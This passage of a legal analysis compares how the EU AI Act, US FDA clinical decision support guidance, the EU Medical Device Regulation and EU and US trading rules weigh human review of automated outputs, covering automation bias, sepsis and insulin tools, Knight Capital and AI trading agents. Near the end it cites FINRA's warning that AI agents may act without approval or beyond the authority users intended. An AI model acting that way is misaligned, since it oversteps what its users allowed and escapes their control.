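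The exemption also removes duties that might have helped. Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to the summaries, so the provider doesn't have to address automation bias, and the city doesn't have to appoint competent reviewers or keep logs. According to the draft, the provider only has to document its assessment and register the system in an EU database.

Several of the Commission's other exempt examples depend on a person in the same way. Software that summarises a conversation between a case handler and an applicant is exempt if the case handler was present and can check the summary. The case handler may not check it, though, and the provider cannot control whether they do. The Commission also accepts that human involvement can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory. Classification can therefore still depend partly on a reviewer who may exist only in the instructions.

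The Commission does consider likely practice in one example. Software for background checks gives job applicants a risk rating, and employers may reject those rated high-risk before anyone reads their files. Although human review is "formally part of the process", the Commission concludes that the rating materially influences who advances. The example suggests that a provider who can foresee rubber-stamping should count it as material influence, but it doesn't settle the case of the summaries, because the background checks also involve profiling and would be high-risk anyway.

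The city's summaries could still lose their exemption in other ways. If the provider promised in its brochure that staff could make decisions in two minutes without opening a report, a disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't preserve the exemption, because the Commission considers everything the provider says about its product. If the city instructed staff to decide from the summaries, it might have changed the system's intended purpose, and under Article 25 it would then take on a provider's duties. That is harder to argue if staff fell into the habit under pressure of work and no manager ordered it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify the point.

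National authorities can also review a classification, order corrections and fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But they would first have to learn what the case handlers were doing, and the EU database records only what the provider submits. The fine also wouldn't apply to an honest provider whose customers became careless, because that provider wasn't trying to avoid the rules.

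Data protection law, which takes into account how people actually use software, may not help much here. The case handlers still weigh the material they read and reach their own conclusions, so a court might well find that they made the decisions, even though the software selected that material.

### Enforcing awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the reference to automation bias will achieve much, even for high-risk systems. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, and the Act's drafting history hardly explains why it names only this one. The duty falls on the provider, who controls the screen design and the instructions. But the bias arises among the deployer's staff, and it also depends on their tiredness, workload, training and whether they are held accountable for the results. Providers may well conclude that a warning is enough,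 and whether warnings reduce the bias is a separate empirical question.

Proving a breach would also be difficult, since awareness is a state of mind. An authority could treat automation bias as evidence that the provider had not made reviewers aware of it. But one wrong approval is rarely enough to show bias, because careful clerks make mistakes too. Psychologists usually need an experiment with many decisions to establish a bias, and recreating a bank's review process as an experiment would probably cost too much.

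The authority would also need to know what the right outcome was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers a selection fair if each minority group's success rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's. Suppose that 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men get interviews. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. The employer could still judge it fair, and EU courts have relied more on context than on such statistics to identify discrimination. If it is unclear whether the reviewer should have rejected the shortlist, accepting it is not clear evidence of bias.

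A provider worried about fines could also design its software to make reviewers doubt it. Reviewers might then reject correct outputs, harming the deployer and the people concerned. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human errors as long as people don't hand decisions over to machines.

The best reply to Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism is that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they supply much of this argument themselves. On their reading, a notice that changes nothing does not satisfy the Act. An authority could then examine the conditions of review rather than the clerk's state of mind. If the records show that a clerk approved 300 refusals at ten seconds each, the bank would struggle to argue that it had given the clerk the necessary support, even if every refusal was correct. Laux and Ruschemeier propose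 that experts examine time stamps in this way. They also want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty keeps up with the evidence. This is still possible, because the standards bodies haven't finished the standards on oversight.

The reply works well for the worst cases but less well for a clerk who spends two minutes on each file and agrees with the software 97 percent of the time, which may or may not be rubber-stamping. The logs that Article 26 requires may not settle the matter, because the AI system generates them automatically. They may record when it produced a score but not what the clerk read.

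The reply also doesn't help with exempt systems, because Article 14 doesn't apply to them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers who claim the exemption should have to address automation bias in their self-assessment. Before selling the medical summaries, their provider would then have to explain what would happen if case handlers stopped reading the reports.

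## Whether a clinician can check the basis: medical device rules

Under the AI Act, a provider usually can't take a system out of the high-risk class by having a person review its output. Such review matters much more under US medical device law, where software that recommends a treatment to a doctor may not count as a medical device if the doctor can check the reasons for the recommendation. Its maker can then sell it without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

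### The four criteria

Congress created this exclusion in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. It is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which govinfo, the US government's document service, publishes. Clinical decision support is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
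2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the intent is not for them to rely primarily on any recommendation when they make a decision about an individual patient.

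The agency explains how it reads these criteria in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January.

The first two criteria concern the software's input. A laboratory glucose result is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Software that looks for tumours in a scan is a device even if a radiologist checks every finding, while software that works from the radiologist's written report may not be. These distinctions have little to do with whether software advises or acts. The FDA notes that it has long regulated products that use images and signals, and Congress apparently did not change that practice. Reading scans is a radiologist's job, so the argument that a doctor cannot check a computer's analysis of a raw signal is weak for scans.

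The third criterion depends on who receives the advice. Nurses, pharmacists and other licensed staff count as health care professionals, but patients and their families don't. A calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to inject is therefore a device, even though the patient decides whether to inject it. The distinction fits the idea that a professional's training and licence already protect the patient. Software that treats a patient by itself can't meet the criterion because it isn't recommending anything.

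### What a clinician must be able to check

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker state who should use the software, on which patients, and what data it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of any clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply even if the software is proprietary.

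*2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, reproduces two examples from the FDA's guidance that differ mainly in what the doctor can check. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks treatments for depression, both by comparing the patient with a database of clinical studies. Neither is for urgent decisions, and the doctor makes the final choice in both cases. The chemotherapy program, which is not a device, gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression program is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies.

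This criterion may be hard to meet for software that learns from data. In another example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA considers it a device because the doctor can't tell what information it took from the record, whether the training cases resemble the patient, or which variables influenced the recommendation. If the algorithm is a large neural network, its maker may not be able to tell which variables mattered either.

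The FDA's recommendations are now somewhat easier to satisfy. In 2022 the agency recommended a summary of the software's "logic or methods". It now recommends a summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user, and mentions logic only as something the summary could include. This is a loss for a doctor who wants to check a particular case, because knowing that a program uses machine learning on hospital records helps much less than seeing a guideline's conditions next to the patient's own results.

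### What changed between 2022 and 2026

In its September 2022 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA interpreted the third criterion strictly. Software failed it by giving a single specific answer, such as a risk score, or by supporting a time-critical decision. The FDA's reason was automation bias. It thought clinicians were more likely to accept an answer shown alone than one shown in a list.

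In *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022), the law firm Ropes & Gray criticised parts of that guidance as narrower than Congress intended. The firm also noted that the FDA had abandoned its 2019 draft's distinction between software that "drives" a patient's care and software that merely "informs" it.

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. Law firms have described the result in conflicting ways. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA backed away from using automation bias and time pressure as factors. But Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* says that software for time-critical decisions remains a device, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA moved automation bias to the fourth criterion. The corrected text supports the last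 two accounts.

| Feature of the software | September 2022 | 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Gives a risk score | Fails the third criterion | The FDA may treat it like a single recommendation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
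| Supports a time-critical decision | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth criterion |
| Could produce automation bias | A reason to read the third and fourth criteria strictly | A reason to read the fourth criterion strictly |

Some of the confusion came from the FDA's drafting. An article in the National Law Review noted that the 6 January version removed most of the language on time-critical decisions from the third criterion but left some behind, perhaps by oversight. The FDA deleted the rest in a correction on 29 January. In a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, two FDA officials confirmed that time pressure still counts under the fourth criterion (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

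The outcome for time-critical software is therefore unchanged, but the FDA now treats single recommendations differently. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Under the 2022 guidance, this software would have been a device subject to the usual rules. Legally it is probably still a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce those rules against it, and could reverse that policy without action by Congress.

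The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate. The guidance's examples suggest that the FDA will apply this condition leniently. In one, a program assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon, though reasonable doctors could disagree about some of those patients. The condition is also somewhat circular. If the software recommends the wrong antibiotic, it has not given the only appropriate option, but a doctor would learn this only by checking the recommendation.

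### A sepsis tool in two forms

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can become much worse within hours. Suppose a hospital buys software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm. The software only advises a nurse or doctor, who decides what to do, but the FDA lists this kind of alarm as a device. It gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision, so it fails the third and fourth criteria. If it also analysed hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings, it would fail the first criterion too, because the FDA treats those readings as a pattern.

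The same company could sell a second tool, for patients already diagnosed with sepsis and now stable. It takes the diagnosis, the laboratory's report on the bacteria and the patient's allergies, and lists the antibiotics that a clinical guideline recommends for the next week of treatment. Beside each drug, it shows the relevant guideline passage and the matching facts about the patient. If the record has no allergy information, the tool shows that it is missing. The FDA gives a similar treatment list for kidney failure as an example of software that is not a device, so the antibiotic list would probably not be one either.

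A list of treatments for use at diagnosis is harder to classify. The FDA accepts that standard order sets for critical care admission can fall outside the definition of a medical device, but it doesn't exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions. A fixed checklist copied from a guideline might be exempt, but a program that ranks drugs for a particular patient in the first hour probably wouldn't be.

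None of these tools delivers treatment, so the US boundary separates some decision-support tools from others, largely according to how much opportunity the clinician has to think.

### The EU's rules on medical software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has no comparable exclusion for advice that a clinician can check. Software is generally a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. In *Snitem* (2017), decided under the earlier directive, the Court of Justice held that software is a device if it uses data about a particular patient to check prescriptions for drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses, even though it does not itself act in or on the body. In the US, the FDA lists drug-interaction alerts for professionals as an example of software that can fall outside the definition of a device.

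The main question in the EU is therefore which class a device belongs to. *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. The requirements become stricter as the risk rises, and an independent *notified body* must take part in assessing most devices above class I before they go on sale.

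Rule 11 of the MDR puts software in class IIa by default if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The software moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I, but according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, virtually no medical software qualifies.

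Rule 11 classifies advice by the harm that a bad decision could do, whether or not a clinician can check the basis for the advice. Both sepsis tools would be medical devices in the EU. The alarm would probably be in class IIb or III, and the antibiotic list in class IIa or higher.

Autonomy matters more under Rule 22, which puts a treatment device in class III, the highest class, if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. The rule's examples are *closed-loop systems*, which measure something in the body and adjust treatment in response, and automated external defibrillators. But a program that only advises can also be put in class III, under Rule 11, if a mistaken decision could kill someone.

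The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December, would amend Rule 11 as part of a wider simplification of device law. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that a Commission speaker described the aim as matching a program's class more closely to its clinical risk. Software that dropped to class I would no longer need a notified body's assessment, the law firm Baker McKenzie notes in *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). It could also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, since that Act generally treats AI in a regulated product as high-risk only if the product needs a third party's assessment.

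Lawyers disagree about how much software would drop to class I. In *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*, A&O Shearman expects that significantly more could. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the changes as modest, with almost all medical software expected to stay in class IIa or above.

The proposal is not yet law, so Rule 11 still applies unchanged. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

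### How devices that act reach the market

Neither system forbids a device from deciding or acting without a clinician. In the US, the maker has to show the FDA that the device is safe and effective enough without one.

IDx-DR was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It tests for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software advises either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result. The software decides whether the patient has tested positive, but people still have to arrange the referral. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 through the *De Novo* route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk.

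The evidence came from a trial described in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none with a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded these to establish who had retinopathy.

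Both methods gave usable results for 819 people. Of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, the software detected 173, or 87 percent, and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 90 percent. Both rates exceeded the targets set before the trial, which were 85 percent for detecting the disease and 82.5 percent for clearing people without it, but the statistical uncertainty in the detection rate extended a few points below its target. The trial did not measure whether the people the software referred went to a specialist or kept more of their sight, but it did test the software as clinics would use it, with no doctor to correct its mistakes.

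Automated insulin delivery is a clearer case of autonomous execution, because the device gives the treatment. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and an algorithm predicts future levels and adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. With up to 288 readings a day, it would be impractical for anyone to approve each adjustment. The wearer usually still enters meals, responds to alarms and can turn the automation off, and so is on the loop.

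The FDA approved the first such system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016 through its strictest review process. *Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* (Bergenstal et al., 2016) reported on 124 people who used it at home for three months. None had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin. But the study had no control group, so it could not show how the same people would have done without the system.

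*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown and colleagues, 2019) later filled that gap for Control-IQ, an algorithm in Tandem pumps. The trial assigned 112 people to the automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 percent, while the control group's stayed at 59 percent. One person in the automated group had ketoacidosis. The FDA authorised the algorithm in December 2019 as a moderate-risk device with special requirements, whereas Rule 22 puts closed-loop systems in the EU's highest risk class.

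Not every device goes through a trial like these. Many moderate-risk devices reach the US market after their makers show the FDA that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, often without new clinical data. But the FDA requires no evidence before sale for software that doesn't meet the definition of a device, because the clinician is supposed to catch its errors.

### Being able to review and actually reviewing

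A clinician who can review a recommendation may not do so. Suppose a doctor with 30 patients always picks the first antibiotic on the sepsis list and never opens the guideline. The list still falls outside the definition of a device, because the fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to enable. The doctor hasn't checked the recommendations, and no regulator has assessed the software. In that respect, these patients are worse off than patients who take the IDx-DR test, although having a doctor choose from a list looks more cautious.

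The 2026 guidance makes this problem worse. The FDA still recognises automation bias, but it relaxed its treatment of software that gives a single answer and deleted its earlier statement that people accept a single answer more readily than a list. Experiments with clinicians could test that statement. If it is right, the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules against some of the software whose users are least likely to check its answers.

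Disclosure may not help much, because a doctor with ten minutes per patient won't read the full reports of 40 clinical studies. The FDA seems aware of this, since it now advises makers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant facts first.

The FDA would probably reply that the law can govern a product more easily than its users' habits. As under the AI Act, a product is classified before it is sold, so those habits don't exist yet. A test based on later habits could treat the same program differently in two hospitals, as the SCHUFA test can treat the same score differently at two banks. US law also largely leaves the practice of medicine to state licensing boards, hospitals and the courts, so a doctor who follows bad advice without checking it may have to answer to them.

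This is a good reason to regulate the product, but it doesn't show that the best test is whether review is possible. A product's design affects doctors' habits, and its maker could measure the effect before selling it. The maker might give 20 doctors 50 cases each, ten of them with a wrong recommendation, and count how many wrong recommendations the doctors accept. The FDA already says that some developers may need usability testing to meet the fourth criterion, though it does not ask for a test like this. The results would be imperfect, since doctors in a study probably check more carefully than doctors at the end of a night shift. Small companies might also struggle to pay for the test.

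The FDA can also act after software goes on sale. Section 520(o)(3) lets the agency bring excluded software back under device law if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. Among other things, it must consider whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis, and the setting where they are meant to use the software. A record of patients harmed by unchecked recommendations could support such a finding. But the duty to report injuries to the FDA applies to device makers, so the agency may never receive such a record for excluded software.

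## Who sets the terms of the order: financial rules

US device law can exempt medical software because a doctor can check its recommendations. EU financial trading rules give human checks much less weight. If software chooses the price, size or timing of an order to buy shares, the firm using it usually has to follow the rules for automated trading, even if a trader approves the order before it goes out. Credit scoring comes mainly under data protection law and the AI Act, but trading and investment advice have their own tests.

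### What counts as algorithmic trading

The EU's main law on the subject is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since 2018. The UK has kept the directive's definition of algorithmic trading, which has two conditions and an exclusion. It appears under *algorithmic trading* in the Handbook of the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

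The first condition is that a computer algorithm automatically determines "individual parameters of orders", meaning their terms. If a fund might buy shares in a manufacturer, the parameters include whether to place an order, when to send it, what price to accept, how many shares to buy, and how to manage the order afterwards, for example whether to offer more if nobody sells. The second condition is "limited or no human intervention", but the definition doesn't specify how much intervention counts as limited. The exclusion covers systems that firms use only to route orders to trading venues such as stock exchanges, process orders without determining any parameter, confirm orders, or handle trades after execution.

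On 26 February, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explained how it interprets these words. Under its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), an algorithm that only informs a trader of an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that the execution is not algorithmic. ESMA had already taken that position in *Algorithmic trading* (2017), a short published answer. But an algorithm that sets any parameter of the order falls inside the definition, even if a trader must authorise each order. ESMA notes that some firms may cite this authorisation as proof that they don't trade algorithmically, but it rejects the argument because an algorithm still determined the terms.

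This reading gives the second condition very little effect. The exclusion mentions only systems that determine no parameters, and ESMA concludes from this that human intervention takes trading outside the definition only if people determine every parameter. A firm could reply that the exclusion just removes some systems that would otherwise qualify, and that a separate condition about human intervention should have some effect of its own. A court might agree, but the firm's reading has an obvious weakness because it could let firms escape the rules by adding a confirm button.

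### An order ticket with one button

Suppose a model fills in an order ticket on a trader's screen to buy 10,000 shares in a manufacturer immediately, for no more than 24.50 euros each. The trader clicks "confirm" and the order goes to the exchange. On ESMA's reading, this is algorithmic trading because the model set the quantity, timing and price, regardless of how long the trader studied the company before confirming.

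| What the software does | What the trader does | Algorithmic trading, on ESMA's reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that the shares look cheap | Decides on and types in the whole order | No |
| Fills in the whole ticket | Clicks "confirm" | Yes |
| Fills in only the price | Enters everything else | Yes |
| Sends the finished order to an exchange | Decides on and types in the whole order | No |
| Splits the finished order into 50 pieces and times each one | Decides on and types in the whole order | Yes |

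In the last row, a person has made what most people would call the investment decision, and only the way it is executed is automated. The test can cover both software that only proposes a price and software that carries out a decision a person has fully made, so it doesn't follow the usual division between advice and action.

The first row is harder to apply than it looks. An alert might read "buy now", and a trader who follows every alert lets the software choose whether and when to trade. If the alert also gives a price and a quantity, the trader can copy them into an empty ticket, producing an order identical to the one in the second row. ESMA doesn't say how much detail an alert may contain before it does more than inform. The same difficulty arose in 2015. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2015), a draft of the detailed rules under MiFID II, would have exempted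 algorithms from testing if they only made investment decisions and people executed the orders.

### Testing, limits and a way to stop

A firm that trades algorithmically must test its systems before using them and again after any material change, which according to ESMA can include retraining a machine learning component. The systems must be able to handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The firm must also have automatic limits that check each order before it is sent: a price band, a maximum value, a maximum number of shares, a cap on messages, and a limit on how often a strategy can repeat. ESMA calls these hard blocks, and traders may not override them on their own. It also recommends soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed.

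While the system runs, both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor it. The firm must have a "kill" function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. It must also assess its compliance every year, article by article. These duties also apply to AI-based algorithmic trading, where they matter more because, as ESMA notes, the AI Act doesn't currently list such trading as high-risk.

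The software failure at Knight Capital, a large US broker, on 1 August 2012 explains most of this list. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described it in a 2013 settlement order. Knight had updated the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the server without the new code, the flag started that function again. The function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and hadn't retested the function.

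Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, the server received 212 customer orders and sent out millions of orders in response. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. Staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Knight lost more than $460 million. A group of investors rescued it within days, and a competitor, Getco, merged with it in 2013.

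Knight's customers had chosen to place those 212 orders. The fault arose afterwards, when the software sent too many smaller orders to carry them out, so more care over the original decisions would not have helped. A person approving every smaller order would have noticed, but Knight could hardly have run its business that way. Proper testing, a cap on repeated orders or a quick way to cancel everything would have prevented or reduced the loss. ESMA now expects firms to check for almost exactly this fault by adding up the smaller orders and comparing the total with the original.

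In the US, under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule. The rule applies whether a person or a program produced the order, so the SEC doesn't have to decide who set the price. The EU is fairly similar in practice, since ESMA expects even firms that trade only by hand to have some controls against mistaken orders, though not the full set.

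### Advice and discretionary management

Rules that protect a firm's clients make a different distinction, between investment advice and discretionary portfolio management. Under MiFID II, *investment advice* is a personal recommendation to a client about one or more transactions. In *discretionary portfolio management*, the client gives the firm a mandate and the firm chooses the trades. Suppose Anna has 20,000 euros in shares. An adviser might recommend that she move half into a bond fund, but nothing happens until she agrees. A portfolio manager could move the money without asking and report it to her later.

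This is close to the difference between a recommendation and a decision, but Article 25 of the directive, reproduced in Eurlexa (2022), requires the firm to assess suitability in both cases. The firm has to learn about Anna's knowledge and experience, her finances and ability to bear losses, and her aims and tolerance for risk. It may then recommend or buy only what suits her. A regulation that supplements MiFID II adds that using an automated system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for this assessment. A firm whose app recommends funds to Anna must therefore make the same assessment as a human adviser, even if she approves every recommendation without reading it.

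Client approval does affect which service the firm provides. *Copy trading* automatically repeats another investor's trades in a client's account. ESMA generally treats it as portfolio management if the client doesn't have to approve each trade, while a service that needs approval may be advice or may only pass on orders. ESMA's *Does automated trading fall within the scope of MiCA crypto-asset services?* extends that guidance to crypto-assets, because the EU's crypto regulation defines the two services in similar terms. The distinction also affects payment, because a portfolio manager generally can't keep commissions from the companies whose products it buys, while an adviser who doesn't claim to be independent often can.

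Duties fall much more sharply when a firm gives no personal recommendation. If Anna chooses a fund herself and tells a broker to buy it, the broker doesn't have to assess whether it suits her. For complex products, the broker checks only whether she has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. A list of the week's most popular funds, shown to every customer, probably isn't advice, although it may well influence what she buys.

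### Discretion in US law

US law also protects clients who make the final choice. A registered investment adviser owes a duty of care and loyalty with or without discretion over the client's account, and brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. A broker who uses discretion must first get the customer's written authorisation, and one with unlimited discretion over an account must generally also register as an investment adviser.

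The US broker rule has an exception for time and price. If a customer asks a broker to buy 500 shares in a particular company, the broker may choose the time and price that day without written authority. Under MiFID II, the same order can count as algorithmic trading if an algorithm chooses either one. The US exception concerns the customer's consent, and a customer who has picked the share and the amount has settled most of what matters to them. MiFID II's definition is concerned with the market, because a badly chosen price can disrupt it whatever the customer wanted.

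SEC staff came closer to the EU's approach in an April 2026 statement on websites and apps that help people trade crypto-asset securities from their own digital wallets. These interfaces turn the terms a user chooses into instructions that a blockchain can read. Under the statement, as reproduced in Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026), a provider can avoid registering as a broker if, among other conditions, users can change any default terms and the interface exercises no discretion over transactions. The provider may not recommend investments or describe one route for a trade as offering the "best price". A filled-in ticket that proposed which asset to buy would almost certainly fail these conditions, even if the user could edit every field.

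The SEC had earlier considered a rule that would have applied to much more than orders. In July 2023 it proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to evaluate the conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, and to eliminate those conflicts or neutralise their effects. The rule could have covered a trading app that used its data to nudge customers towards frequent trades because the firm earned more from them, even if the app made no formal recommendation. The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025 (SEC, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025). It withdrew 13 others at the same time (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, 2025), and would have to issue a new proposal to revive any of the 14.

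### Agents that trade and pay for customers

AI agents make it easy for an ordinary customer to hand over everything from finding an investment to buying it. On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced that customers could direct agents to trade shares and make purchases on their credit cards. Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that an agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reports that the agents come from other companies and that customers connect them to Robinhood's systems.

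The separate account caps what a customer can lose through a faulty agent, much as a hard block does for a trading firm, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the trades. Earlier that month, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins had said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, and that the agency would not dictate which models they use. He was speaking for himself rather than the Commission (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). His principle works for a broker that builds its own agent, but it is much less clear who has deployed an agent when one company develops it, another provides the account and the customer connects the two.

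In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats wrote to Atkins with 13 questions about this problem. They pointed to disclosures in which platforms disclaim any control, supervision or auditing of the agents. They asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They requested answers by 31 July. As of 13 August, the personal blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).

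Existing US rules still apply to the broker. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* mentions the market access rule and the duty to supervise trading. It is unsettled how a broker can supervise trading by an agent it doesn't control. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokers, has so far offered firms points to consider. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that their steps can be hard to trace. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms think about where to put a person in the loop, how to record what agents do and how to restrict their actions.

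The same arrangement would be awkward under MiFID II. If Anna ran an agent at home, the duties on algorithmic trading wouldn't apply to her, because she isn't an investment firm. Her broker might be responsible instead, because ESMA considers a firm to be trading algorithmically when it executes orders from another market participant's algorithm. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, finds it unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant only outsourced trading. An agent that chose Anna's investments under a standing instruction would also look a lot like a portfolio manager, so its developer might need a licence.

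Payments raise a simpler version of the problem, because payment law has long depended on the customer's consent. UK rules often require customers to prove their identity when they pay, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. The law firm Pinsent Masons says these rules are based on a person starting each payment and are poorly suited to an agent making many of them. The FCA said in March that it would consider whether payment regulation needs to change for agents. Payment Expert (2026) describes this as a step beyond the FCA's usual policy of applying existing rules to new technology.

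*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a broader UK study commissioned by the FCA's board, followed in July. It describes five roles for people: operators use AI as a tool, collaborators plan and act with it, consultants decide after it recommends, approvers authorise what it has prepared, and observers watch it act within agreed limits. Mills expects customers to set limits in advance more often and approve single steps less often. He considers the existing regulatory framework sound overall, but warns that oversight can weaken if reviewers are overloaded, lack information or rely too readily on a model. He also expects new market-wide risks, since many agents built on similar models might move money at the same time. A confirm button would do little to prevent this if thousands of customers accepted the same recommendation.

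### Is it right to ignore the click?

Regulators have a good argument for ignoring a trader's confirming click when the concern is harm to markets. A supervisor can tell from a system's design whether it sets the price, without having to judge how carefully the trader looked at the screen. Ignoring the click also means that firms gain nothing by hiring people to press the button. A limit on order size works even when the trader is tired or distracted.

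A trading error in May 2022 supports the last point. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The FCA, which fined the bank in 2024, found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings without reading them all. Automatic limits blocked more than half of the order. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of the rest before the trader cancelled the order, and Nordic share prices briefly plunged. The crash prompted ESMA to review firms' controls, and part of the 2026 briefing draws on that review.

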